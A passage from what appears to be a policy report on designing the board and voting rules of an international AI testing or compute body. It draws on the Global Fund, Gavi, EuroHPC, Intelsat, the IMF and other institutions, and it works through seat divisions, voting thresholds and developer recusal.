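| Contributing governments | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Recipient governments | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Civil society and affected communities | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Foundations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Companies | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| UN agencies and the World Bank | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Research institutes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent individuals | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | 21 |

Gavi's nine independent members represent no constituency. The board can choose them for skills it lacks, such as auditing, and they answer to no government or company when the other members disagree. But no electorate can remove them, and a board that selects its own independent members may pick people who think like its existing members. Because independents hold nine seats, contributing and recipient governments together have only 10 of the 27 votes, five each.

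The Pandemic Fund relies on parity between governments. Its board treats recipient countries as co-investors because they also spend their own money on preparing for outbreaks. While governments were still negotiating the rules, the Devex opinion article *Here we go again … Pandemic preparedness financing* similarly argued that a poor country unable to pay $50 million into the fund could contribute by strengthening its own health system. An AI body could likewise recognise contributions such as testers' time, test questions in neglected languages, or incident reports.

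In the spring of 2022, a World Bank paper mentioned civil society only as a possible observer, and Kates and colleagues record objections from several advocacy and expert groups. The board that governments formed later that year had two voting members from civil society. The timing is consistent with the objections having worked, though other pressures may also have mattered.

### Civil society seats at fourteen institutions

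Kates and colleagues compared 14 institutions, most of them in global health, using their governing documents and 22 interviews. They counted civil society as represented only if an institution's rules reserved board seats for it, and six institutions met that test. The Global Fund, the Global Partnership for Education, the Stop TB Partnership and Unitaid each reserved 15 per cent of their voting seats. Gavi reserved 3.5 per cent, which corresponds to one seat in 28 when its non-voting chief executive is included. UNAIDS, the UN's joint AIDS programme, reserved 13 per cent of its board seats for civil society but gave them no votes.

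The other eight, including the World Health Organization, founded in 1948, reserved no seats. Most of the institutions with reserved seats were founded after 2000 or grew out of the campaign against HIV. Affected communities had seats on the Global Fund's board from the start but no vote until 2004, two years after its launch. Founders can therefore correct an omission later, but the people left out may have to campaign for the change.

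The value of a formal vote is less certain. UNAIDS describes its NGO members as full participants in practice. At the World Health Organization's assembly, civil society groups may make only brief remarks on an agenda they did not help to write, often after governments have negotiated the outcome. The Global Financing Facility, a fund for the health of women and children, has a better arrangement for groups without votes. An advisory group that includes civil society meets just before the committee that allocates the money, and one interviewee thought this timing gave the advisory group some influence.

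The interviewees generally preferred a fixed seat to informal consultation. Many had held such seats, so one would expect them to value the arrangement. The comparison also doesn't measure whether boards with civil society votes make better decisions.

A board seat is of limited use to a member without time to prepare. Government officials and large foundations usually have staff to summarise the board papers, but civil society members often read them alone and without pay. UNAIDS pays for an office that supports its NGO delegation. An AI board would need something similar, because its civil society members would be arguing with companies that have policy departments.

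### The example board

The earlier division of the eighteen seats made the voting terms easier to explain, but the four lists lead to a different division. From here on, the example board has the following seats.

| Group | Seats | Division |
|---|---:|---|
| States that host leading developers or pay most of the budget | 6 | Hosts first, then the largest contributors |
| Other states, by region | 6 | Africa 2, Asia and the Pacific 2, Latin America and the Caribbean 1, all remaining states 1 |
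| Non-state members | 6 | Evaluators or researchers 2, civil society 2, developers 2 |

The technical panel could identify the host states by listing the developers of the most capable models. Most of these companies are American or Chinese, so contributions would probably decide about four of the first six seats. The board should recalculate the list every three years, as the Global Fund's donors do, and a state that loses its place would return to its region. A large new contributor would then replace the smallest one instead of waiting years for a vote, but the displaced state may cut its payment.

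The regional seats could easily reproduce Africa's problem at the Global Fund. If all 54 African states joined, each of the two African seats would represent 27 countries, more than either African constituency does at the Global Fund. Adding a third African seat would mean taking one from another region or enlarging the board. Founders can at least set a date for reviewing the regional division and pay for a small office to support each shared seat.

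The non-state group is an exception to the rule that members of a group should want similar things. Under the Global Fund's logic, developers would sit with the states that host them, and civil society with the states that mostly live with the effects of AI. But seating developers with their host states would strengthen the alliance most likely to suppress an unwelcome finding. In a mixed group of six, the two developers need the votes of at least two of the other four members to win a majority of the group. Evaluators may be tempted to side with developers who are also their customers, so the group should exclude evaluators that earn most of their income from developers.

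Organisations of the same kind should elect each pair of non-state members. Elections are straightforward for developers, who are few, but harder for civil society, because almost everyone has some stake in AI. The Global Fund deals with only three diseases, yet its single community member has to represent people with any of them on several continents. The founders of an AI body could reserve one civil society seat for groups from developing countries, as the Global Fund does. Civil society would hold two of the 18 votes, or 11 per cent, which is below the 15 per cent at the four institutions mentioned above. All non-state members together would hold a third of the votes. At the International Labour Organization they hold half, split equally between employers and workers.

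### Whether developers should vote

The developers' two votes are the most disputable part of this design. The main argument for them is that they could help the body get access to models. If submission is voluntary, companies are more likely to accept rules on storage, secrecy and publication that they helped to adopt. Developers also know where a rule is unworkable, for example because it would require testers to copy a model to a computer that isn't secure enough. They will lobby the board in any case, and with a seat they would have to defend their position in front of the other members.

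Some boards already include the industry they deal with. Vaccine manufacturers vote on Gavi's board, even though Gavi buys vaccines. The Devex article also praises the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, in which governments, companies and civil society jointly oversee the disclosure of payments for oil, gas and minerals. The article argues from experience that such boards take more effort at first but usually produce more durable results, though this is an advocate's judgement. The Initiative is relevant here because the companies on its board are also the ones under scrutiny.

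Gavi is an imperfect precedent for giving developers seats, because the manufacturers on its board do not vote on whether a vaccine is safe. Regulators and the World Health Organization judge that, whereas an AI evaluation body makes the safety judgement itself. Its board would set the threshold for calling a model dangerous, and both developers on the board would have an interest in a high one. The two companies might also learn about their competitors' weaknesses from confidential papers. Even without a vote, developers have considerable power because they can stop submitting models.

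This last point makes observer status a serious alternative. Observers attend and speak but do not vote. Kates and colleagues' interviewees found informal participation weak, but they were mostly thinking of civil society groups, which have little to withhold. A developer would lose less than an NGO from having no vote, because the body would still listen to a developer whose model it wants to test. Adan and colleagues proposed this status for companies in the institute network. But observers can read the board's papers, so the body would need separate rules on who sees a finding before publication.

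Recusal is a narrower restriction. A member keeps its vote on other matters but leaves the room and abstains when the board discusses one in which it has a direct interest. For the power-grid finding, this should cover the developer of the model, its competitor in the other developer seat and probably the home government. With fifteen members remaining, publication would need ten votes if the rule requires two thirds of those taking part, but still twelve if it requires two thirds of all seats. Under the second rule, each recusal has the same effect as a vote against publication, which could help the developer block the finding.

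The example board keeps the two developer seats but requires their holders to recuse themselves from any motion about a named model. They can still vote on the budget and on general rules, where the other sixteen members can outvote them. Giving developers votes is a concession in return for access to their models, and it makes sense only if the body depends on voluntary testing. Where a law or contract already guarantees that testers can examine the models, founders have much less reason to offer developers more than observer status. The case for votes is stronger at a compute facility, because developers may be paying users, but they should still leave the room when the board divides machine time between them and other applicants.

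## Setting the majority needed for a decision

The example board has eighteen members, so the threshold for passing a motion could be anywhere from ten votes to all eighteen. A higher threshold makes it harder to outvote a member who will bear the burden of a decision, but the board has to bargain for longer and will fail to pass some useful motions.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this trade-off precise in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). As Dougherty summarises their argument, the best threshold minimises the sum of two costs: the harm decisions do to people who did not want them, and the effort of reaching a decision. If bargaining took no effort, a group should require unanimity. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) apply similar reasoning to states and conclude that every existing system is unsatisfactory in some way. They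 attribute this more to the difficulty of the problem than to the great powers.

When members of an AI board are outvoted, the harm might fall on a developer whose model's weakness becomes public, but slow decisions might leave power grid operators without a warning for another three months.

A small change in the threshold can also have a large effect on whether a proposal passes. If all eighteen members voted by tossing a coin, at least ten would vote yes 40.7 per cent of the time, at least twelve 11.9 per cent, and at least fourteen 1.5 per cent. Real members agree far more often than this, but the chance of passing still drops steeply as the threshold rises for any board whose members are evenly divided.

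Outvoted members can also refuse to cooperate afterwards. Maggi and Morelli (2003) modelled organisations that cannot force sovereign states to follow decisions, and found that unanimity was the best rule under a wide range of conditions. Their result applies well to a rule requiring members to have their developers submit models, since a voluntary body cannot compel a government that voted against it. It applies less well to publishing a finding, which the secretariat can do without the outvoted member's help, though the member may retaliate later by withdrawing access. The designer should therefore ask, for each type of decision, whose cooperation the body will need after the vote.

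### How high other organisations set the threshold

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) gives figures from a dataset of 266 organisations compiled by the political scientists Blake and Payton. In the period after the Second World War, about 45 per cent used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity (which here includes consensus) and 20 per cent weighted votes. Forethought describes the overview as a rough note that relies partly on conversations with language models. It is a useful guide to the general pattern, but a designer should check any individual rule against the treaty.

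Many organisations use different thresholds for different decisions. The World Health Organization decides ordinary matters by simple majority but requires two thirds to set its budget, pass amendments or appoint its director-general. The World Trade Organization requires two thirds to admit a member and three quarters to waive a member's obligations. NATO requires unanimity, as does the Council of the European Union on tax and security. In Forethought's survey, the strictest rules usually apply to money, security or changes to the founding text.

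Some evidence suggests that organisations get more done when their decisions don't require consensus. Sommerer and his co-authors found that organisations whose members pool their authority, for example by accepting majority votes, perform better at making decisions. Forethought also cites a survey in which people who work at international organisations associated consensus rules with weaker problem-solving. Neither finding is conclusive, because states that already agree may be more willing to accept majority voting, and the survey measured only perceptions.

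Almost all international organisations have official voting rules, but in practice many decide by consensus (Lockwood Payton 2010). The voting threshold still influences negotiations, because members can work out who would win a vote and therefore whose objections they need to accommodate.

### The Global Fund's two separate counts

Under the Global Fund's bylaws, the board must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, any voting member can call a vote. To pass, a motion needs the support of two thirds of the members present in each of the board's two ten-member voting groups.

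Two thirds of ten is 6.67, so with everyone present a motion needs seven votes in each group. Four members of one group can block it even if the other sixteen support it. A motion can therefore pass with 14 votes, seven from each group, while another fails with 16, ten from one group and six from the other.

Attendance changes these numbers. The board can do business when more than half of each group is present, along with the chair or vice-chair.

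| Members present in a group | Yes votes needed | Members who can block |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

If two members of a group are absent, three of their colleagues can block a motion, instead of the four needed at full attendance. At the minimum attendance of six in each group, a motion passes with four votes from each, so eight members can bind a board of twenty. A group can also prevent the board from meeting if five of its members stay away, one more than it takes to defeat a motion in a full meeting.

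Bernard Rivers, who founded an independent watchdog for the Fund and observed its board meetings for a decade, considered the rule too strict. Rivers (2014) reports in *Options for Reforming the Global Fund Board* that delegations sometimes threatened to organise a blocking minority if they did not get their way. He argues that the two counts were necessary at first to reassure everyone that rich donors could not push through whatever they wanted, but that this principle had since become secure. He proposes a single count requiring two thirds of all members, or 14 of 20 votes, to pass a motion.

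One way to compare the two rules is to count the patterns of votes that pass a motion under each. Twenty members who each vote yes or no can produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, patterns. In one group of ten, 176 patterns have at least seven yes votes (120 with seven, 45 with eight, ten with nine and one with ten). A motion needs at least seven yes votes in each group, so 176 × 176 = 30,976 patterns pass, or 2.95 per cent of the total. Under the single count that Rivers proposes, 60,460 patterns have the required 14 or more yes votes, or 5.77 per cent, which is nearly double the share.

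These percentages assume that support and opposition are equally likely, which is too pessimistic for a motion that the secretariat has prepared well. If each member instead had an 80 per cent chance of voting yes, independently of the others, the motion would pass 77 per cent of the time with two counts and 91 per cent with one. The single count still makes decisions easier, but the Fund's existing rule would block fewer motions than the figure of 2.95 per cent suggests.

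Rivers's proposal would mostly weaken small factions. The three NGO and community members, who now need one ally to block a motion, would need four. To pass a motion, the donor side would need four votes from the other side instead of seven. A united side could still block any motion, because the other side's ten votes would fall short of the fourteen required. Rivers relies on his own observation and interviews with more than two dozen people, and he does not count how many good motions the existing rule had stopped. The Fund has since amended its bylaws several times, but the May 2022 version still counts the two sides' votes separately.

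A group requirement can be easy to meet, as it was on one of the boards that Rivers compared with the Fund's. In 2014 the board of the Global Partnership for Education could pass a motion with ten of its nineteen votes, as long as these included at least one donor country, one developing country, one multilateral agency, and one member from civil society, business or foundations. The three multilateral agencies could therefore block a motion on their own only if all three refused to support it.

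### Two thirds overall, with a check on each group

A board can also count all the votes together but require a minimum level of support within each group of members. The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, which helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has an executive committee of seven developing and seven developed countries. If the committee can't reach consensus, a motion needs two thirds of the votes overall and a majority in each group.

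When all fourteen members vote, a motion needs ten votes overall, including at least four from each group. The group requirement changes the outcome only when a motion gets seven votes from one group and three from the other, because every other way of reaching ten includes at least four from each. Any five members can block a motion, as can any four from the same group. Of the 16,384 possible voting patterns, 1,401 (8.55 per cent) pass a motion, compared with 8.98 per cent without the group requirement.

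Percentages from boards of different sizes are hard to compare, so it helps to apply the Multilateral Fund's formula to the Global Fund's twenty seats. A motion would need 14 votes overall and six in each group, and 5.2 per cent of possible voting patterns would pass it. This is much closer to the 5.77 per cent under a plain two-thirds count than to the 2.95 per cent under the Global Fund's actual rule, so most of the protection in the Multilateral Fund's formula comes from the overall threshold.

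The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, has a similar rule but more groups. Bräuninger's *When Simple Voting Doesn't Work* describes its Council of 36 states, which is divided into four chambers. One chamber has four of the largest consumers of the minerals, another has four states that have invested heavily in seabed mining, and a third has four major exporters from mines on land. The other 24 states, most of them developing countries, form the fourth. Most decisions need the support of two thirds of the Council and fail if a majority in any chamber is opposed.

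If every state votes, a motion needs 24 votes, so any thirteen states in the Council can block it, as can any three in the same small chamber. The separate veto gives the chamber of 24 no extra power, because a majority of that chamber is thirteen, which is already enough to defeat the motion in the overall count. The rule therefore gives special protection only to the three small chambers, whose cooperation the Authority particularly needs.

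The wording of the veto determines what happens in a tie. If a chamber of four splits evenly, the motion survives, because two opponents are not a majority. It would fail if the rule required a majority in favour, which is how Forethought describes it. Bräuninger refers at one point to blocking minorities of two states in the small chambers, but in his worked example a motion passes with the support of only two of the four consumers. Designers should test the draft of any such clause on a tied vote.

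Bräuninger also tried to find out whether chambers lead to better decisions. He used records of negotiations from 1973 to 1975 to estimate the positions of 150 states on how much seabed mining to allow, how much to charge for it and how to share the revenue. He then calculated which policies would be stable in the Council of 1996, meaning that no coalition with enough votes would want to replace them. Under a single count of 25 votes, the nearest stable policy was about 5.5 units from anything the consumer states wanted, on scales from 1 to 10, compared with about 3.7 units under what he took to be the actual rule.

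He also tested a stricter rule that required a majority in favour in every chamber. Some stable policies then suited the consumers fully, but the range of stable policies was roughly a hundred times larger than under the actual rule. The Council cannot change a stable policy, so stronger protection for each chamber would also have left it stuck with many more inherited policies.

This exercise illustrates the trade-off well but does not record what the Council did. The preferences it used were more than twenty years old, and Bräuninger had to estimate positions for states that had not spoken on an issue. His theoretical argument is more useful to a designer. Separate chambers help when groups have clearly different interests and the institution cannot work without each of them. Where there is no lasting division, a single count of votes may be better. For an AI testing body, the states that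 host the leading developers meet both conditions, because without them there may be no models to test.

### Three equal chambers at the Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for certified timber, gives voting power to businesses and campaign groups, so it resembles the example board more closely than the Seabed Authority does. Its members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber, and each chamber has one third of the total vote however many members it has. Each chamber also splits its vote equally between members from richer countries and members from poorer ones. If a chamber had 200 members from richer countries and 50 from poorer ones, the vote of each member from a poorer country would count four times as much as that of a member from a richer one.

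Under this arrangement, an industry cannot gain power by encouraging more companies to join, because new companies would only divide the economic chamber's third into smaller pieces. The same arrangement would suit an AI body with open membership, where a large developer might otherwise sign up dozens of its business partners.

The passing majority is a separate choice, and with three equal chambers its exact wording can determine whether each chamber has a veto. Two united chambers can override the third if a motion needs at least two thirds of the vote, but any united chamber can block a motion that needs *more than* two thirds. The same is true of the example board, where any two groups hold exactly twelve of the eighteen votes. Its rules should therefore require "at least two thirds" instead of "two thirds", unless the founders mean to give each group a veto.

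### Two rules for the example board

The older formulas suggest two rules for a board with three groups of six. A motion passes under *every group in favour* if more than half of each group votes for it. It passes under *no group opposed* if at least two thirds of the whole board votes for it and no group has a majority voting against it.

Requiring two thirds of each group instead of a simple majority would make no difference when all six members vote, because both thresholds are four votes. In a group of seven, a majority is four and two thirds is five. With three groups of six, a motion that wins a majority in every group has at least twelve of the eighteen votes, which is two thirds of the board.

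Eighteen members can vote in 2¹⁸, or 262,144, patterns. In a group of six, 15 patterns have four yes votes, six have five and one has six, so 22 patterns have at least four. Under *every group in favour*, all three groups must have at least four yes votes, so 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 patterns pass.

Under *no group opposed*, the count starts with the 31,180 patterns that have at least twelve yes votes. Some of these have to go because four or more members of one group vote against the motion. Since a motion with twelve yes votes has at most six opponents, this can happen in only one group at a time. There are three cases for any given group:

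- Four members vote against it (15 ways), and at most two of the other twelve do (79 ways), which gives 1,185 patterns.
- Five vote against it (6 ways), and at most one of the other twelve does (13 ways), which gives 78.
- All six vote against it and nobody else does, which gives 1.

That makes 1,264 patterns for each group and 3,792 for all three, which leaves 27,388.

A different calculation confirms the result. A group avoids opposing a motion if at least three of its members vote yes, which can happen in 20 + 15 + 6 + 1 = 42 ways. Three groups therefore have 42 × 42 × 42 = 74,088 such voting patterns. Of these, 46,700 have only nine, ten or eleven yes votes and miss the overall threshold. Subtracting them leaves 27,388.

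| Rule | Share of patterns that pass | Chance of passing if each member is 80% likely to vote yes | Fewest members who can block |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| At least 12 of 18, with no group requirement | 11.9% | 95% | 7 |
| No group opposed | 10.4% | 92% | 4 in one group, or 7 overall |
| Every group in favour | 4.06% | 73% | 3 in one group |

The last two rows differ by a single blocking vote, but that difference greatly affects how often the board can act. *No group opposed* is the better default because it makes the board only slightly slower than a plain two-thirds count and still protects each group from a decision that most of its members reject. *Every group in favour* should apply only where failing to decide does little harm.

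### Abstentions and recusals

A two-thirds rule has to state which members are counted in the total. The Global Fund counts the members present, so on a literal reading an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If six members in one group vote yes, one votes no and three abstain, the motion fails because six of ten is less than two thirds. It would pass if the three abstaining members left the room before the vote. The Multilateral Fund counts only members who are present and voting, so the same motion would pass there with six votes out of seven.

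Abstention is useful to a government that cannot publicly support a motion but does not want to stop it, which is a good reason to count only votes cast. But two yes votes could then carry a group if the other four members abstain. The example board could avoid this by requiring at least three yes votes in each group. Under *no group opposed*, the founders also need to define a majority of a group. If it means a majority of those entitled to vote, three opponents in a group cannot block a motion when the other three members abstain.

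In a full group of six, a majority and two thirds both require four votes, so three members can block a motion. When the home government is recused, five members remain in its group. Blocking a motion would still take three of them under a majority rule, but only two under a two-thirds rule. The home government's closest allies may well be among those five, and requiring "more than half" of each group prevents a recusal from making it easier for them to block a motion.

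### Decisions without a meeting

Between meetings, the Global Fund's board can use a no-objection procedure, in which a motion passes unless four members of one voting group object. The same number can block a motion at a meeting everyone attends, so a small faction has little to gain from moving a question from one procedure to the other.

If five members of a group support a motion and the other five say nothing, the motion fails in a meeting but passes in the written procedure. The bylaws treat members as having taken part if they received proper notice, even if they never opened the email.

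Motions to refuse funding follow a different rule and pass unless at least four members of each group object, so stopping one takes at least eight objections. A refusal would stand even if all ten members on the recipients' side and three on the donor side objected. This makes it easier to refuse money than to spend it, as does the rule for ordinary votes, which lets four donors stop a grant.

The procedure would suit approving the monthly list of computing time that a technical panel has ranked, or replacing a panel member who has resigned. It works poorly for anything that members have to study. A delegate who speaks for 27 African countries and has one assistant cannot consult them all in five days, and a secretariat under pressure could send out an awkward motion in late December. The founders should list the matters that qualify and allow at least two weeks for replies. If enough members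 object, the motion should go to the next meeting, where members can amend it, instead of being dropped.

### When groups vote as blocs

The calculations so far assume that members of the same group can vote differently. If each group always votes as a bloc, every group has a veto under any rule that requires some support from each group or lets a majority of one group block a motion. This holds whether the rule requires two thirds of each group's votes, a simple majority or, as at the Global Partnership for Education, a single vote.

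If each of the three groups votes as a bloc, there are eight possible combinations of votes. Under both *every group in favour* and *no group opposed*, a motion passes in one of them, when all three groups support it. Under a plain count of twelve votes, it passes in four, because any two groups can override the third. The founders therefore have to decide whether they could accept a permanent veto for each group, which either of the first two rules may create.

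Changing the threshold cannot solve this problem, but the composition of the groups can make it less likely. The example board's mixed non-state group will seldom agree on everything, and the group of host states and large contributors would probably include both the United States and China. A group of only developers could much more easily agree on a shared position before each meeting.

### Matching thresholds to decisions

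A high threshold favours the outcome that follows when a motion fails. Suppose the example board decides by *every group in favour*. If it has to vote to publish the power-grid finding, three members of one group can keep it secret. If findings become public automatically unless the board votes to withhold them, three members of one group can insist on publication. Before choosing a threshold, a designer should therefore establish what happens if a vote fails.

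*Every group in favour* therefore suits the disclosure rule suggested earlier, under which the board votes only to withhold a finding. Once the two developers and the home government have recused themselves, a motion to withhold needs three of the five remaining host states and contributors, four of the six regional states and three of the four remaining non-state members. Two evaluators could block the motion. Even if they were wrong to do so, the public text would still leave out the most dangerous details.

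Under *no group opposed*, four host states could prevent the board from ever setting a threshold for calling a model dangerous. The founders should therefore write an initial threshold into the founding agreement, to stay in force until the board votes to change it.

Changes to seats and voting rules deserve strong protection, because a temporary majority could use them to make itself permanent. But African governments' long campaign for a third seat on the Global Fund's board shows how hard it can be to correct an early division of seats. Requiring more than four votes in each group would make such corrections even harder. The table applies these choices to the example board when all eighteen members vote.

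| Decision | Rule | Fewest members who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda and procedure | More than half of the votes cast | 9 |
| Routine approvals between meetings | No-objection procedure | 4 in one group, or 7 overall |
| Budget, strategy and appointment of the chief executive | No group opposed | 4 in one group, or 7 overall |
| Changes to the danger threshold or the disclosure rule | No group opposed | 4 in one group, or 7 overall |
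| Withholding a finding | Every group in favour | 3 in one group; after recusals, 2 non-state members |
| Changes to seats or voting rules | Every group in favour | 3 in one group |

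## Weighting votes by money or computing power contributed

Under the thresholds above, each member has one vote, whatever it pays. A government that covers 40 per cent of the cost of a shared data centre may not accept this, because it has to justify the spending at home and other members could outvote it and spend its money on things it opposes. It could probably also afford to build a smaller data centre by itself instead. Weighted voting makes such a country more willing to join by giving members different numbers of votes, usually in proportion to their contributions.

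Smaller members lose influence in exchange. A country with 3 per cent of the votes will rarely change a decision, but it is bound as fully as the largest contributor. In its survey of voting theory, Forethought concludes that weighted votes attract powerful states but expose weaker ones to exploitation and make members less likely to comply. The founders of the International Seabed Authority rejected weighted voting, and the United States seems to have stayed out for that reason. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands, however, joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with only about 3 and 1 per cent of the votes. Both are rich and unlikely to need its loans, so they are a poor guide to what a borrower would accept.

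### Who votes at EuroHPC

EuroHPC buys and runs supercomputers with money from the European Union, national governments and private partners. Its voting rules come from *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, which the Council of the EU amended in 2024 and 2026.

The governing board has one representative from the European Commission, on behalf of the Union, and one from each participating state. The Union holds half the votes and has to cast them together. How the states share the other half depends on the decision.

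| Decision | How the states share their half | What a motion needs |
|---|---|---|
| Membership, administrative budget, executive director, rules on access to supercomputers | Equally | The Union and at least 50% of the states' votes |
| Plans for buying machines, choice of host | Among EU member states only | The Union and at least 55% of those states, with at least 65% of their population |
| Tenders for a particular machine, and its transfer to the host, sale or closure | In proportion to contributions to that machine | At least 75% of all votes |
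| Research and skills programmes | Equally in a first vote, among EU member states in a second | The Union and at least 55% of the states' votes, then the population rule |

Contributing money gives a state extra votes only in the third row. A state that has contributed nothing to a machine has no vote on that machine's tender or sale, but it has the same vote as everyone else on the appointment of the executive director. The board must try to reach consensus before any vote, and the regulation does not show how often those attempts fail.

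In the third row, the Union holds 50 of the 75 percentage points that a motion needs, so the states must supply at least 25 of their 50. Suppose three countries pay 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the national share of a machine, which gives them 30, 15 and 5 points. The first country can pass a motion with the Union or block one alone, while the other two cannot block one even if they vote together. If the three instead pay 45, 35 and 20 per cent, the Union needs any two of them, so the country that pays 45 per cent has no more power than the one that pays 20. Absent members count in the total, so staying away has the same effect as voting against.

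The Union, by contrast, has half the votes and a veto for both the largest and mid-range machines, although it pays up to half the cost of the largest and at most 35 per cent for mid-range ones. A state that fails to pay what it has promised loses its votes until it pays.

Private members cannot vote on any matter. The regulation names two industry associations as private members, one for supercomputing and one for data, AI and robotics. Together with their member organisations, they must contribute at least €900 million, but their chairs attend the board only as observers. They have more influence earlier in the process, because they draft the research agenda and appoint up to six of the twelve members of the group that advises on it. A company would therefore find it easier to influence EuroHPC's research than its choice of machines.

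### How EuroHPC divides machine time

The Union's share of the hours on a machine is proportional to its share of the cost, up to 50 per cent on the largest machines and 35 per cent on mid-range ones. If a large machine costs €400 million over its lifetime and the Union pays €160 million, the Union gets 40 per cent of the hours and the host state gets the other 60 per cent. Where several states host a machine together, they agree how to divide their share of the hours.

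The Union's hours are open to users throughout the EU and in associated countries, and public-sector users pay nothing. A university in Malta can therefore apply for time on a machine that Malta did not help to buy. As a general principle, experts review the applications. EuroHPC may sell at most 20 per cent of the Union's hours to companies for commercial use, at market prices.

The board sets the access rules under the first row of the table, so a state that hosts a large machine has no more say over the Union's hours than any other state. The board also monitors how many of these hours go to each country and each type of user, and can change each type's share. This arrangement guarantees funders a return without letting them decide who else may use the machine.

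### What changed for AI factories and gigafactories

The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) added AI factories, which are supercomputing centres with staff and services for training AI models. It did not change the voting rules. It treats AI-optimised supercomputers like the other large machines, so the Union pays up to half the cost and receives up to half of the computing hours. It did change who gets those hours, because the board must now provide dedicated access for start-ups and small firms, and only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI are eligible.

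The next amendment, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), covers AI gigafactories, which should have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the most powerful AI factories. A consortium that includes private companies builds and runs each one. The Union pays up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, one or more states at least match this, and the consortium pays the rest as well as all the running costs. If the Union pays 17 per cent and the states together pay the same, the consortium pays the remaining 66 per cent. The Union and the states receive computing hours in proportion to what they paid.

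The consortium gets no vote on EuroHPC's board in return, and the Union keeps half of the votes despite its smaller contribution. The board chooses the consortium and sets the rules for the Union's hours under the population rule in the second row of the table. Norway and Iceland, which participate in EuroHPC but are outside the EU, have an equal vote on access to ordinary supercomputers but none on access to gigafactories.

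For gigafactories, contributions determine votes only on decisions about the site's public governance body, a small group made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site. The 75 per cent threshold still applies on EuroHPC's board, but only money earns votes, whereas contributions in kind also count for ordinary supercomputers.

The consortium manages the site but needs the public governance body's approval for access deals with foreign entities that might threaten the EU's security or other strategic interests, major changes to ownership or finances (including moving critical equipment out of the EU), and significant changes of purpose. For a public investor with a minority share, a veto over a few specified decisions may be more useful than 34 per cent of the votes on everything. With votes alone, the consortium could outvote it on the sale of the site.

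No gigafactory has yet operated under these rules. The call for proposals opened on 30 July 2026, with up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven sites (Avcioglu, 2026, *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*). EuroHPC and 18 member states will jointly buy computing time from the winners, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The call set a deadline of 12 November 2026, and the Commission expected to announce awards by early 2027.

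### Intelsat's changing threshold

EuroHPC's largest contributor is the European Union, to which most of its other members belong. Intelsat, a consortium founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, had a harder problem because its largest member, the United States, did not need the others. According to Forethought, the United States could have built a satellite system alone but was willing to give up some control for the public relations benefits of an international organisation.

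Votes in Intelsat depended on how much each member used the system. Under the interim agreements, an important decision needed the votes of the United States plus another 12.5 per cent of the total. The United States could therefore veto any such decision, but it needed the support of at least one European country to pass one, because the other non-European members did not have 12.5 per cent between them. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could get without European support.

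European governments could therefore delay a decision but not stop it. During the 60 days they could ask for something in return for their votes, such as manufacturing contracts for their companies, and the United States had a reason to bargain if it was in a hurry. Otherwise it could wait and turn to other partners. Everyone knew this from the start, which must have weakened the European position even while the higher threshold applied.

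The later, definitive agreements required two thirds of the weighted votes for substantive decisions. This threshold applied to all countries and replaced a requirement that had named only one. The United States still had a large share of the votes because it used the satellites heavily, but that share could now fall as other countries used them more.

Weighting votes by use, as Intelsat did, would be risky in a shared compute facility, though some proposals for international AI projects take Intelsat as their model. Members with large laboratories would use the most computing hours and gain the most votes, and they could then vote themselves more hours. Weighting votes by contribution is safer because a member has to give something up to increase its share.

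### The IMF, ITER and the Global Environment Facility

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic distress, bases votes mainly on the size of each member's economy. It distributes about 5 per cent of the votes as basic votes, which help the smallest members. The rest depend on quotas, which draw on a formula combining national income, openness to trade, the variability of payments from abroad, and currency reserves. The formula narrows the differences between countries slightly by raising the result to the power of 0.95, so a country that scores five times as high as another before this step scores about 4.6 times as high after it.

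Amending the IMF's founding agreement or changing members' quotas takes 85 per cent of the votes, so any member with more than 15 per cent can block either. Forethought notes that only the United States can do so alone. The United States can therefore also block attempts to remove its veto, because other members could reduce its share of the votes only by changing the quotas or amending the agreement. Founders who want voting weights to follow contributions should have the secretariat recalculate them on fixed dates, without a vote.

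Voting weights can outlast the payments that justified them. Forethought quotes a criticism that World Bank votes matched financial contributions reasonably well at the start, but that some large shareholders, especially the United States, now have influence out of proportion to what they currently pay. EuroHPC avoids this by calculating its weighted votes separately for each machine, so contributing to an old machine gives a member no votes on the next one.

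ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, is closer to an AI project in its membership, which includes the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU. It weights votes by contribution, giving the EU about 45 per cent and each other member about 10 per cent. But members must agree unanimously on the budget, the choice of director-general, new members and changes to cost sharing. Rival powers have accepted unequal votes on a technical project, although only with a veto over the matters they cared about most.

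The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, requires a double majority when its council cannot reach consensus. A decision then needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating countries and of countries that have provided 60 per cent of total contributions, so neither donors nor recipients can pass a motion alone.

### Five members, three rules

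Suppose five members contribute 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent of a compute facility's budget, and each either supports or opposes a motion. That gives 32 (2⁵) possible combinations of votes. The table compares three rules.

| A motion needs at least | Can the largest member block alone? | Other members who can block | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 75% of the money | Yes | The 25% member with any other, or the 15% and 12% members together | 7 |
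| 60% of the money | No, it needs one ally | Any three of the other four, except the three smallest | 13 |
| 60% of the money and 60% of the members | No, it needs one ally | Any three | 12 |

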